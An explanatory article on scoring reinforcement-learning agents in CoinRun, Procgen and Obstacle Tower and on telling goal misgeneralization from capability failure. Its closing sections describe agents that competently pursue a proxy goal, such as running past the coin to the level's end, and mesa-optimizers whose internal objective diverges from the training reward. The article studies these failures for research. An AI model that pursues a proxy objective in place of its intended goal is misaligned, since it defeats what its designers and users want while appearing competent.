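# Return-based scoring in CoinRun, Procgen and Obstacle Tower, and how to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill

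## Reinforcement learning, return and held-out levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect more of a numerical reward. Video games suit its study because they provide pictures to react to, buttons to press and a score. Researchers built CoinRun (December 2018), Obstacle Tower (2019) and Procgen (2019–2020), each a game or collection of games, to test whether a program that has learned to play some levels can also play levels it has never seen. All three score the program by the reward it collects on the new levels. A program may score low because it plays the new levels badly, or because it skillfully pursues something that went together with the reward on the old levels but no longer does.

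### One episode of CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game much simpler than games like Sonic the Hedgehog. An *episode* is one attempt at one level. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character at once. The episode ends when the character dies or touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal player needs 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level.

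The *agent* is the program that controls the character. At each time step it receives an *observation*, which in CoinRun is a 64-by-64-pixel color image centered on the character. Cobbe and colleagues also painted two small squares into a corner of the image to encode the character's velocity, which a single still image would not show. The agent then chooses an *action*, such as running right or jumping, and receives a number called the *reward*. In CoinRun the reward is zero at every step except the one on which the character touches the coin, so running right and staying alive earn nothing in themselves. The coin is worth 10 in the later Procgen version of the game, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

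The rule by which the agent gets from an observation to an action is its *policy*. In all these experiments the policy is a neural network, which takes in the image and puts out a probability for each action. The *return* is the total reward of one episode:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. With a single coin worth 10, the return of a CoinRun episode is either 10 or 0. An average return of 7 over many episodes therefore means that the agent got the coin in 70 percent of them, and it means nothing more than that. A return of 0 covers a character that died at the first obstacle as well as one that stood still until time ran out.

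Training uses a slightly different quantity, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the reward by 0.999 for every step that passed, so a coin worth 10 counts for about 9.5 after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500. This rewards the agent for reaching the coin sooner. Researchers usually report scores without this discount.

### How the agents learn

Most agents in this line of research learned by *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm. It adjusts the network's weights directly to make actions that turned out well more probable and actions that turned out badly less probable. Training alternates between having the agent play with its current policy and updating the policy from the record of that play. In the CoinRun experiments, 8 workers each ran 32 copies of the game for 256 steps, producing a record of about 65,000 steps.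 PPO went over this record three times before the next round, and training ran for 256 million steps in all. The algorithm is called "proximal" because it limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the one that produced the record.

PPO judges an action by comparing its outcome with a prediction, so the network has two outputs. The *actor* is the policy itself and chooses the actions. The *critic* uses the current observation to predict the return still to come. Suppose the critic predicts 6 as the character approaches an obstacle. If the character jumps and soon reaches the coin, the return is higher than predicted and PPO makes that jump more probable in similar situations, whereas if the character dies, PPO makes it less probable.

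Once training is over, only the actor affects what the character does, so the critic's predictions can be wrong about a new level without changing the character's path. The two outputs can also track different features of a level, and Langosco and colleagues tested whether this happens in CoinRun.

PPO strengthens whatever behavior came before reward on the training levels, regardless of why the designers gave the reward. On those levels, running to the right-hand end and going to the coin are the same behavior.

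### Levels from a seed

A program generates the levels of CoinRun, a technique that game designers call *procedural generation*. The program starts from a *seed*, a whole number that fixes every random choice it makes, so the same seed always yields the same level. There are about 4 billion possible seeds. The program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences its choices of how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduces Procgen, which extends the method to 16 games, including CoinRun. Procgen's generators also vary the artwork and where and when things appear.

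Researchers separate training levels from test levels simply by generating them from different sets of seeds. A *held-out level* is a test level that the agent did not train on but that comes from the same generator with the same settings. The *generalization gap* is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. A wide gap means that much of what the agent learned applies only to the levels it trained on.

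A held-out level differs from the training levels only in what the generator varies. CoinRun's generator varies the terrain and obstacles a great deal, but it always puts the coin at the far right. No number of held-out levels can therefore show what the agent does when the coin is somewhere else. Testing that requires changing the generator, as Langosco and colleagues did when they placed the coin at a random reachable spot. A test level from a changed distribution is called a *shifted level*.

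### Why separate test levels were new

Testing a system on data it did not train on is basic practice in most of machine learning, but it was not in reinforcement learning. The standard benchmark was a collection of Atari 2600 games, and researchers commonly reported an agent's score on the same games it had trained on. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that the field tended to "train on the test set".

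The habit mattered because an agent can play an unvarying game without understanding anything on the screen. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses without looking at the state of the game. It had once beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Researchers responded by adding randomness to the games. With *sticky actions*, for example, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose, which is enough to disrupt a fixed sequence of button presses.

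Zhang and colleagues showed that it is not enough to expose a neural network that has memorized its levels. They trained agents on small grid mazes with good and bad objects to collect, scaled so that the best possible return was always 2.1, and tested them on mazes from separate seeds. In a second version of the experiment they flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes, with a probability of one half. The flips stayed the same whenever a maze came up again. Since no general rule predicts them, an agent can do well on such mazes only by memorizing them. For their simplest mazes and a convolutional network (the usual kind for images), the average returns of the three best agents were these:

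| Training mazes | Regular rewards, training | Regular rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With regular rewards, the training return is perfect in every row, while the test return ranges from below zero to perfect. The training return alone therefore does not predict how the agent will act in a new maze. With random rewards, the network still memorized 1,000 mazes almost completely. Zhang and colleagues then tested the overfitted agents in their training mazes with sticky actions and random starting positions. The scores stayed high because a slightly disturbed path through a training maze still resembles the paths the network was trained on.

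Nichol and colleagues took 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog games and set 11 aside for testing, though they let agents practice on each test level for a million time steps. PPO scored 3,128 with joint training on the other 47 levels and 1,489 without it, while human players scored 7,438. After roughly 50 million steps of joint training, however, further progress on the training levels no longer improved the test scores. This is overfitting, though the memorization was less stark than in the mazes. A scripted method that used no input from the screen and replayed its most rewarding button sequences scored 1,904, better than PPO without joint training.

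The Sonic benchmark's reward also differs from CoinRun's. In Sonic, the reward grows with the character's horizontal distance from the start, so moving right is the task. CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, and moving right happens to lead there.

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on four arcade-style games in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*. In one game, modeled on the dungeons of The Legend of Zelda, the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door while avoiding enemies or killing them for extra points. An agent trained on a single human-designed level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the other four human-designed levels and two sets of generated ones, it scored between −0.58 and 0.51, which was worse than pressing buttons at random in four of the six cases. An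 agent trained on a new generated level every episode, with difficulty that rose as it improved, did much better, scoring 4.51 out of a possible 6.87 on new levels at the hardest setting.

Other work from 2018, discussed by Cobbe and colleagues in the CoinRun paper, tested agents on altered modes of Atari games and found that standard remedies for overfitting in image classifiers also helped there. The Procgen team later imitated the Atari setup by training agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games, but when the team put the levels in random order, it found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

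### Two ways to miss the coin

These studies established that researchers need new levels to measure what an agent has learned, but they did not establish what a poor result on a new level means. In replays, Justesen and colleagues saw their Zelda agent reliably kill and dodge enemies but only sometimes take the key and leave through the door. They could not tell whether the mazes were too hard to navigate or whether the agent had "a lack of motivation towards the key and door".

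In Justesen and colleagues' version of Frogger, where a frog has to cross roads and rivers, the agent's success is also hard to interpret. The agent always headed for the goal, and they suspected that it learned this easily because the goal is always at the top of the screen. An agent that had only learned to go up would look the same in every replay. Their agent won 57 percent of generated levels at the hardest setting but none of the five human-designed ones, and they were not sure why.

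Langosco and colleagues gave the two explanations separate names. The *intended goal* is what the training reward pays for, in CoinRun the coin. A *proxy goal* is something that coincided with the reward in training and that the agent pursues instead, such as the right-hand end of the level. Now let the coin lie halfway through:

- In a *capability failure* the agent no longer acts competently, so the character dies, gets stuck or wanders about and never reaches the coin.
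- In *goal misgeneralization* the agent competently pursues a proxy goal, so the character clears the obstacles, passes the coin and arrives at the right-hand end.

An earlier version of the work by Langosco and colleagues used the name "objective robustness failure" for goal misgeneralization.

Both characters finish with a return of 0, so evidence other than the return is needed to tell whether an agent has lost its skill or is using it to pursue the wrong goal.

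## What CoinRun, Procgen and Obstacle Tower measured

The teams that built the three suites attributed low scores on new levels to a lack of skill. The CoinRun and Procgen team blamed overfitting, while the Obstacle Tower team suspected that agents lacked memory and couldn't cope with unfamiliar graphics. The case for overfitting is much stronger, because the CoinRun and Procgen team varied the number of training levels and showed how scores changed with it.

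### CoinRun: more levels, smaller gap

In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in how many levels they could practice on. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a newly generated level in every episode and went through about 2 million of them. Every agent trained for the same number of steps. The team then averaged each agent's score over 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on held-out levels, with no further learning during these tests. They ran the whole experiment five times with new training sets.

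They also compared two networks. Nature-CNN is a three-layer convolutional network that researchers often use for Atari games, and IMPALA-CNN is a deeper one. These are the percentages of episodes in which the agents got the coin:

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, held-out | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
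| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks got nearly every coin in training but missed a third of the coins on held-out levels. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the Nature-CNN agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still overfit noticeably with 16,000. IMPALA-CNN needed fewer levels, and with 4,000 its generalization gap was under 2 points, compared with 12 for Nature-CNN. Since adding levels narrowed the gap, the agents trained on few levels must have learned things about the terrain and obstacles that did not carry over to new levels.

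A small gap does not imply a high score. With unlimited levels, Nature-CNN had almost no gap, yet it missed one coin in ten. Overfitting cannot explain those misses, because the agent almost never trained on the same level twice. IMPALA-CNN missed only one coin in fifty under the same conditions, so Nature-CNN was probably limited by its smaller network.

Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried several *regularization* techniques, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, noticeably narrowed the gap. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had a smaller effect. Test scores also rose when the team painted randomly colored rectangles over the observations, or used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining the rectangles,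 batch normalization and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, so the team suspected that all three address similar causes.

Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. In some runs the team occasionally replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and in others they raised the *entropy bonus*, a term in PPO that favors policies whose action probabilities stay spread out. Both changes improved generalization by about the same amount, though training was slower and the team doubled its length to 512 million steps.

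The CoinRun paper also describes a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered across platforms in a larger level. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting them all earns another 9. An agent that just ran right would not score well there. After 2 billion steps, agents with 100 training levels averaged 14.0 in training and 2.2 on held-out levels, and the gap nearly vanished at 6,400 levels (11.7 against 11.4). In a third game, made of random mazes, the gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 training mazes and fell to about 1 with 64,000. The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize therefore depends heavily on the game.

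### Procgen: sixteen games and one score

Cobbe and colleagues gave Procgen's 16 games the same image size and the same 15 actions so that one training program can handle them all. Each game has a hard and an easy setting. On hard, they train agents on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours of GPU time per game. For researchers with less computing power, they recommend the easy setting with 200 levels and 25 million steps, which takes about three hours. In both settings, they test the agent on the game's full distribution of levels.

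The Procgen team chose 500 training levels after training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000. In almost every game, agents overfit strongly to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. With about 500 levels, agents were beginning to generalize, which left room for a better algorithm to improve on their results.

In many games, the training score also rose as the set grew past a certain size. This surprised the team, because a network trained on labeled examples often fits a larger set less well. They attributed the rise to an implicit curriculum, because a large set contains easier levels where an agent can learn skills it needs for the harder ones.

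The baseline results at 500 levels again show that the gap between training and test scores is hard to interpret by itself. In some games, the gap was small only because the agents also played badly on the training levels. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels had a very wide gap, even though they rarely got past the twentieth level in training.

The team also varied the size of the network. Versions of IMPALA-CNN with two and four times as many channels learned faster and generalized better, while Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn. A low Procgen score can therefore result from a network that is too small.

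The 16 games pay different amounts, so Cobbe and colleagues rescale each game's return before averaging. The *normalized return* is

$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average return and the other two values are constants for each game. To find $R_{min}$, the team trained a policy with its observations masked out, so that it had to act without seeing anything. In 11 games $R_{max}$ is the highest return possible. In three others it is the average of the highest achievable returns over many generated levels. In StarPilot and FruitBot the practical maximum was not obvious, so the team used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps.

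For CoinRun, $R_{min}$ is 5 and $R_{max}$ is 10. Suppose an agent gets the coin in 75 percent of episodes. Its average return is 7.5, and its normalized return is

$$R_{norm} = \frac{7.5 - 5}{10 - 5} = 0.5$$

An agent that gets the coin in a share $p$ of CoinRun episodes has a normalized return of $2p - 1$. A normalized return of 0 therefore means that the agent got the coin in half the episodes. An agent that sees neither the coin nor the obstacles also scores 0, presumably by running and jumping to the right and surviving about half the levels. An agent that never gets the coin scores −1, even though the scale is meant to run from 0 to 1.

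The $R_{min}$ of 5 also depends on the coin being at the far right. If researchers moved the coin, a blind agent would collect it in a different share of levels, and they would have to measure $R_{min}$ again for a normalized return of 0 to mean the same thing.

The constants for some of the other games, in the easy setting, show how much this share varies:

| Game | What earns reward | $R_{min}$ | $R_{max}$ | $R_{min}$ as a share of $R_{max}$ |
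| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Maze | Finding the cheese | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Heist | Stealing a gem behind locks | 3.5 | 10 | 35% |
| Miner | Collecting diamonds, then leaving through the exit | 1.5 | 13 | 12% |
| BigFish | Eating smaller fish and outgrowing the rest | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |

In games with several sources of reward, different outcomes can also produce the same return. In Miner, an agent can earn reward by collecting diamonds without ever leaving through the exit. Averaging returns over Procgen's 16 games mixes these cases further. The average is useful for ranking algorithms, but it does not show what the agents did.

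### Obstacle Tower and the locked doors on floor 5

In *Obstacle Tower*, Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) describe a game in which a character climbs a tower in a three-dimensional world. Each floor has rooms that may contain enemies, pits, puzzles, or a key to a locked door. The tower can have up to 100 floors, but they used a 25-floor version in their experiments. An episode ends when the character hits a hazard, runs out of time or reaches the top. The character gains time by completing floors and collecting blue orbs.

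The agent receives an image of the scene, the number of keys it holds and the time left. With the *sparse* reward, it earns 1 for each completed floor. The *dense* reward adds 0.1 for each door it opens, puzzle it solves or key it picks up. Agents learned little with the sparse reward, so the team trained them with the dense one but reported the number of completed floors. An agent that picked up keys but never finished a floor would have earned reward in training but scored 0 in the results.

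Juliani and colleagues tested agents and people in three conditions:

- *No generalization:* training and testing take place in one fixed tower.
- *Weak generalization:* after training on 100 towers, the agent is in one of five new towers.
- *Strong generalization:* the new towers also have an unfamiliar visual theme. The team trained on the Ancient and Moorish themes and tested on the Industrial theme, which has other textures, colors and shapes.

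They used PPO and Rainbow, a method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to and learns from a store of past play. For each method they trained one agent on a single tower and another on 100 towers, for 20 million steps. The 15 human players were employees of Unity Technologies, the company behind the game, and had five minutes of practice. The average numbers of completed floors were these:

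| Test condition | Humans | Rainbow, 100 towers | Rainbow, one tower | PPO, 100 towers | PPO, one tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No generalization | 15.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak generalization | 15.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Strong generalization | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Locked doors first appear on floor 5, and the agents trained on 100 towers did not get past them. Juliani and colleagues suggested this was "possibly" because the agents had no long-term memory and could not remember which doors they had found locked. They thought the Rainbow agent trained on a single tower got further because it had memorized the way to the key and the door.

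The scores give this explanation only limited support. Rainbow, the better of the two agents trained on 100 towers, averaged 4.8 floors in the fixed tower, which is consistent with getting stuck at the locked doors. In new towers it averaged 3.4, so it often failed on floors that have no locked doors. PPO completed at most one floor, so the locks on floor 5 cannot have stopped it. A floor count shows where an agent stopped, but not whether it forgot the door, did not recognize the key or had never learned to look for one.

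An agent without such a memory later got past floor 5. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a plain network that saw only the current image and the two before it. They gave it fewer actions to choose from and limited the tower to 10 floors. The agent quickly learned to reach floor 5, made no progress for about 10,000 rounds of training, and then slowly improved. In new towers with familiar themes, it reached floor 6 on average and sometimes completed every floor, though most of its episodes still ended on floor 5.

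Pleines and colleagues also watched the agent play. It usually wandered through all the accessible rooms until it picked up the key by chance, and sometimes it ignored a nearby key. It repeatedly tried the same locked door without a key, although one of its inputs indicated whether it had one. They attributed most of this to missing short-term memory. They also suggested that the agent may never have received an image that showed the rotating key clearly, because it acted on only every second image. The network may also have made little use of the input for the key, which was one number alongside more than 3,000 visual features.

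The replays also show that the agent tended to go through doors whether or not they led anywhere useful, sometimes all the way back to the start. The floor count does not capture this behavior, which could come from poor memory or from a learned preference for doors over exits. Pleines and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

Juliani and colleagues interpreted the low scores in the strong condition as a sign that the algorithms are "very brittle with respect to their visual inputs". However, three of their four agents had completed only about one floor even in familiar themes, so their scores could not fall much. The fourth, Rainbow with 100 training towers, fell from 3.4 floors to 0.8. The human average also fell, from 15.6 floors to 9.3.

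Pleines and colleagues provide better evidence that graphics matter. They tested their agent in the same five towers under every theme, and it reached about floor 6 in familiar themes but only about floor 1 in two unfamiliar ones. The change of theme clearly caused the drop, but it could have done so in more than one way. The agent may have failed to recognize doors and pits, or it may have learned to head for a color or shape that marked the way out in the training themes but was missing or in the wrong place in the new ones.

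Unity held a public challenge in 2019. According to Pleines and colleagues, who draw on the company's announcement, the winner reached floor 19.4 on average and the runner-up floor 16, and nobody else beat the human average of about 15. The four best entries got past floor 10, which has a difficult block-pushing puzzle, by adding recordings of human play to PPO. Pleines and colleagues came seventh without using recordings.

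Alex Nichol, who won the challenge, first trained a policy to imitate human play and then kept his agent's behavior close to that policy. He also trained a separate network to spot objects such as doors and keys, and fed the agent its output along with a record of rewards, actions and key possession over the last 50 images. These additions helped with memory, vision and exploration, so his success does not show which of them the earlier agents had lacked. The challenge also used only hidden towers in familiar themes, which corresponds to the weak condition, so it did not address the problem with unfamiliar graphics.

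### The 2020 competition

In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, hosted a competition based on Procgen. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered and that the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions. Participants submitted training programs rather than trained agents. The organizers ran these programs on the 16 public games and on four new games that participants never saw and so could not tune their programs for.

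Each program could train for up to 8 million steps and two hours on one GPU. In the generalization track, it trained on 200 levels per game. The organizers then tested the resulting agent on 1,000 randomly chosen levels and averaged its normalized return over the 20 games. A separate track measured sample efficiency, meaning how much a program learns from limited play, and did not cap the number of levels.

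The team TRI won both tracks, scoring 0.608 with 200 levels and 0.768 with unlimited levels. The organizers' PPO baseline scored 0.200 and 0.370. Much of the improvement came from careful tuning, which almost all the finalists did, and from wider networks, which several used. The runner-up in generalization, MSRL, kept the basic PPO algorithm and raised its score to 0.529 with tuning, a larger network and an L2 penalty.

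Some finalists did well in only one track. MSRL did well in generalization but came seventh in sample efficiency, and the runner-up in sample efficiency came eighth in generalization. So playing well after limited practice on many levels is partly a different ability from playing well after practice on few levels. The organizers measured both by return.

Each finalist's program ran three times per track, and only the best run counted. This favors programs whose results vary a lot, and every score somewhat overestimates what the program usually achieves.

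### More reliable averages of the same quantity

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticized reporting the best of several runs for this reason. Their main concern was that researchers train each algorithm only 3 to 10 times per game and compare single averages. Scores vary between training runs of the same algorithm, so a new algorithm can look better by luck. They trained several algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that comparing medians reliably would take about 50 to 100 runs, more than is feasible for most projects.

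They therefore recommended statistics that are more reliable when there are few runs. One is the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores. With 16 games and 10 runs per game, this means dropping the lowest 40 and highest 40 of the 160 normalized returns and averaging the remaining 80. A few exceptional scores have little influence on the interquartile mean, and it varies less than the median from one set of runs to another.

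Agarwal and colleagues use a *stratified bootstrap* to show how uncertain such an average is. For each game, they draw 10 runs at random from the 10 available, allowing repeats, and then recompute the average. They do this thousands of times and use the range containing the middle 95 percent of these averages as a confidence interval.

A third statistic is the *probability of improvement* of algorithm $X$ over algorithm $Y$:

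$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of games, and $P(X_m > Y_m)$ is the probability that a run of $X$ scores higher than a run of $Y$ on game $m$. A value of 0.5 means neither is more likely to score higher. When Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published Procgen results, UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating PLR, an algorithm it was supposed to improve on. Several other claimed improvements had a probability of 50 to 70 percent.

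They also found that many researchers divided each Procgen score by PPO's score on the same game. A few games on which PPO does badly can then dominate the average, so they recommended going back to the constants $R_{min}$ and $R_{max}$.

All of these statistics are computed from returns, so they can clarify whether one algorithm really earns more reward than another, but they cannot recover information missing from the returns. If an agent runs past a coin in every episode, a narrow confidence interval makes it more certain that the agent's score is low, but does not explain why the agent misses the coin.

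The interquartile mean can even hide such an agent. In the example with 160 scores, an algorithm could fail completely in all ten runs of four games, and the mean would leave out those 40 scores. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a *performance profile*, which includes them. It is a curve that gives, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceeded it.

### How researchers score Procgen now

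The easy setting with 200 training levels has become the usual choice. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) calls this the standard protocol, with agents trained on levels 0 to 199 and tested on levels 200 and up. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same training levels but tests on the whole easy distribution, and it normalizes each run before averaging.

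Some papers use Procgen without studying generalization. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, reports returns on the 200 training levels, as a percentage of a baseline algorithm's return. Agarwal and colleagues' recommendations have also spread to work on other games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, uses the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals as its main measure.

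At test time, a program can either draw an action at random according to the policy's probabilities (*sampling*) or always take the most probable one (*greedy* selection). Researchers still leave this important choice largely to their software. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven use sampling for agents trained with methods like PPO. In nine of these, the test code contains no explicit choice between the two methods. Six projects also report a running average from tests during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy.

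To see how much the choice matters, Keshari trained PPO agents on eight games in the easy setting and tested the same networks both ways. For comparison he measured the return of a player that presses buttons at random on the same levels. The average returns on held-out levels for three of the games were these:

| Game | Random play | Trained agent, sampling | Trained agent, greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
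| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the trained agent scored five times as high as random play when it sampled its actions, but lower than random play when it selected greedily, always taking the most probable action. Keshari suspects that a greedy agent repeats a failing move where a random one would eventually find a better move, but he did not isolate the cause. In the 2020 competition, one team's agent had got stuck when it selected greedily and died too early when it sampled freely, so the team settled on sampling with less randomness. In other games, such as FruitBot, greedy selection gave the higher score.

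Keshari's results come from a single researcher and weak agents. He trained them for 8 million steps, about a third of what the Procgen team recommends, with six runs per game. On held-out levels, the CoinRun agents got 57 percent of the coins, for a normalized return of 0.14, which is little better than the blind policy behind $R_{min}$. Their generalization gap was only 0.02, but with returns this low, a small gap doesn't show that they generalized well.

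Random play in CoinRun scored lower still, with 33 percent of the coins and a normalized return of −0.34. A player that had learned which buttons to press but could not see the screen scored 17 percentage points higher, entirely through habits that don't require seeing the coin.

Longer training did not solve the problem in Heist. After 25 million steps, with a different training setup, the agents' average return rose to 6.94 on training levels but was only 3.00 on held-out levels, about the same as random play. The agents had clearly learned something about the 200 training levels, but their return on held-out levels does not show whether they could no longer find the keys, ignored the locks or looked for something other than the gem.

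## Why the same low return can have two causes

How much we can infer about an agent's goal from its return depends on the levels used. In CoinRun, a wrong goal can go undetected on held-out levels because the coin is still at the far right. An agent that just heads for the right-hand end earns the full 10, and its generalization gap could be close to zero.

On shifted levels, the wrong goal does lower the return, but so does clumsiness in an agent that is after the coin.

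### Two agents with a return of 5.9

Take an invented example. Agents A and B both get the coin on 95 percent of held-out levels. Researchers then move the coin to a random reachable spot and run both agents on the same 1,000 shifted levels. They sort the episodes by whichever of these outcomes comes first:

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gets the coin | 590 | 590 |
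| Reaches the right-hand end without the coin | 10 | 360 |
| Dies or runs out of time | 400 | 50 |
| Average return | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Each agent missed the coin in 410 episodes. B reached the right-hand end in 88 percent of those episodes, and A in 2 percent (second row). B mostly ran past the coins it missed, while A mostly died or got stuck.

Comparing the shifted levels with the held-out ones would not have revealed this, because both agents' returns fell from 9.5 to 5.9. Moving the coin can make a coin-seeking agent less competent, for example if reaching the coin now takes a jump the agent never practiced.

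A little arithmetic shows where the information goes. Let $s$ be the share of episodes in which the character gets to either the coin or the end, and $c$ the share of those episodes in which it gets the coin. Then

$$\text{average return} = 10 \times s \times c$$

For A, $s$ is 0.60 and $c$ is 0.98. For B, $s$ is 0.95 and $c$ is 0.62. Both products round to 0.59, and the return depends only on the product.

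Roughly, $s$ reflects skill and $c$ reflects the goal, but other things affect both. An episode ends when the character touches the coin, so an agent that heads for coins faces fewer obstacles on average than one that runs to the end. B may also have picked up many of its 590 coins only because they were in its way. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that A also ignores coins and simply dies more often, because A ran past only 10 coins in the 600 episodes where it got far enough to do so, while B ran past 360 on these levels.

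Normalizing the return would not help, because A and B would get the same score whatever the right constant is. With Procgen's constants for CoinRun, $R_{min} = 5$ and $R_{max} = 10$, both agents score 0.18, but that $R_{min}$ no longer applies once the coin has moved. If a blind policy picked up 30 percent of the moved coins, $R_{min}$ would be 3 and both agents would score 0.41. If it picked up 60 percent, $R_{min}$ would be 6 and both would score slightly below zero.

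### How the two failures got separate names

AI safety researchers described such failures before anyone had tested for them in CoinRun. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training agents with a *reward model*, a program that learns from a user's feedback what the user wants and rewards the agent accordingly. They warned that an agent might still not do what the reward model rewards. They called the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to be optimizing, judging by its behavior, the *reward-result gap*.

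Many of the causes they listed are reasons an agent learns badly: rewards that are too rare, unsuitable training settings, and too little exploration. They also listed changes in the environment. The reward-result gap therefore covers both agent A and agent B.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes *mesa-optimizers*, trained networks that themselves search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on some internal objective. Training selects a network for its performance on the training reward, but the network's internal objective only has to agree with that reward in the situations that came up in training.

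Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these training mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red would lead to the same behavior. The agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may reliably go to the blue doors, or it may reliably go to the red objects and earn nothing. In the second case, they write, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". An agent so confused by the blue doors that it wanders aimlessly would also earn nothing.

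Watching a network play CoinRun cannot show whether it is a mesa-optimizer, because that depends on how the network works inside. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Hubinger and colleagues used the term *behavioral objective* for the objective that a system appears, from the outside, to optimize.

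One of the co-authors of that paper published a short note a few months later. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, observed that people usually think of robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in new situations. He suggested two axes instead, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". Applied to CoinRun with a moved coin, they give four cases:

| | The agent pursues the coin | The agent pursues the right-hand end |
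| --- | --- | --- |
| Its skill carries over | High return | Low return: it runs past coins, like agent B |
| Its skill breaks down | Low return: it dies on the way to coins, like agent A | Low return: it dies on the way to the end |

Three of the four cases produce a low return. The table also shows why Mikulik thought more robustness is not always better. Making agent B more skillful would only make it reach the wrong place more reliably. For some systems, he would rather they be totally confused in a new situation than competently pursue the wrong objective.

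Mikulik admitted that the single axis has a clear measure, the drop in performance outside the training distribution, while his two axes had none. William_S proposed one in a comment on Mikulik's note. Researchers would infer a reward function from how the system behaves in the new situation, then train a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and count the training steps this takes. The original system would count as highly capable if matching it took many steps, whatever its goal.

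This would probably work for agent B, whose behavior clearly suggests that its goal is the right-hand end. It could go badly wrong for agent A, because the inference depends on a prior assumption about the agent's skill. If we assume that A did exactly what it intended, we have to infer a reward function under which falling into pits is a success.

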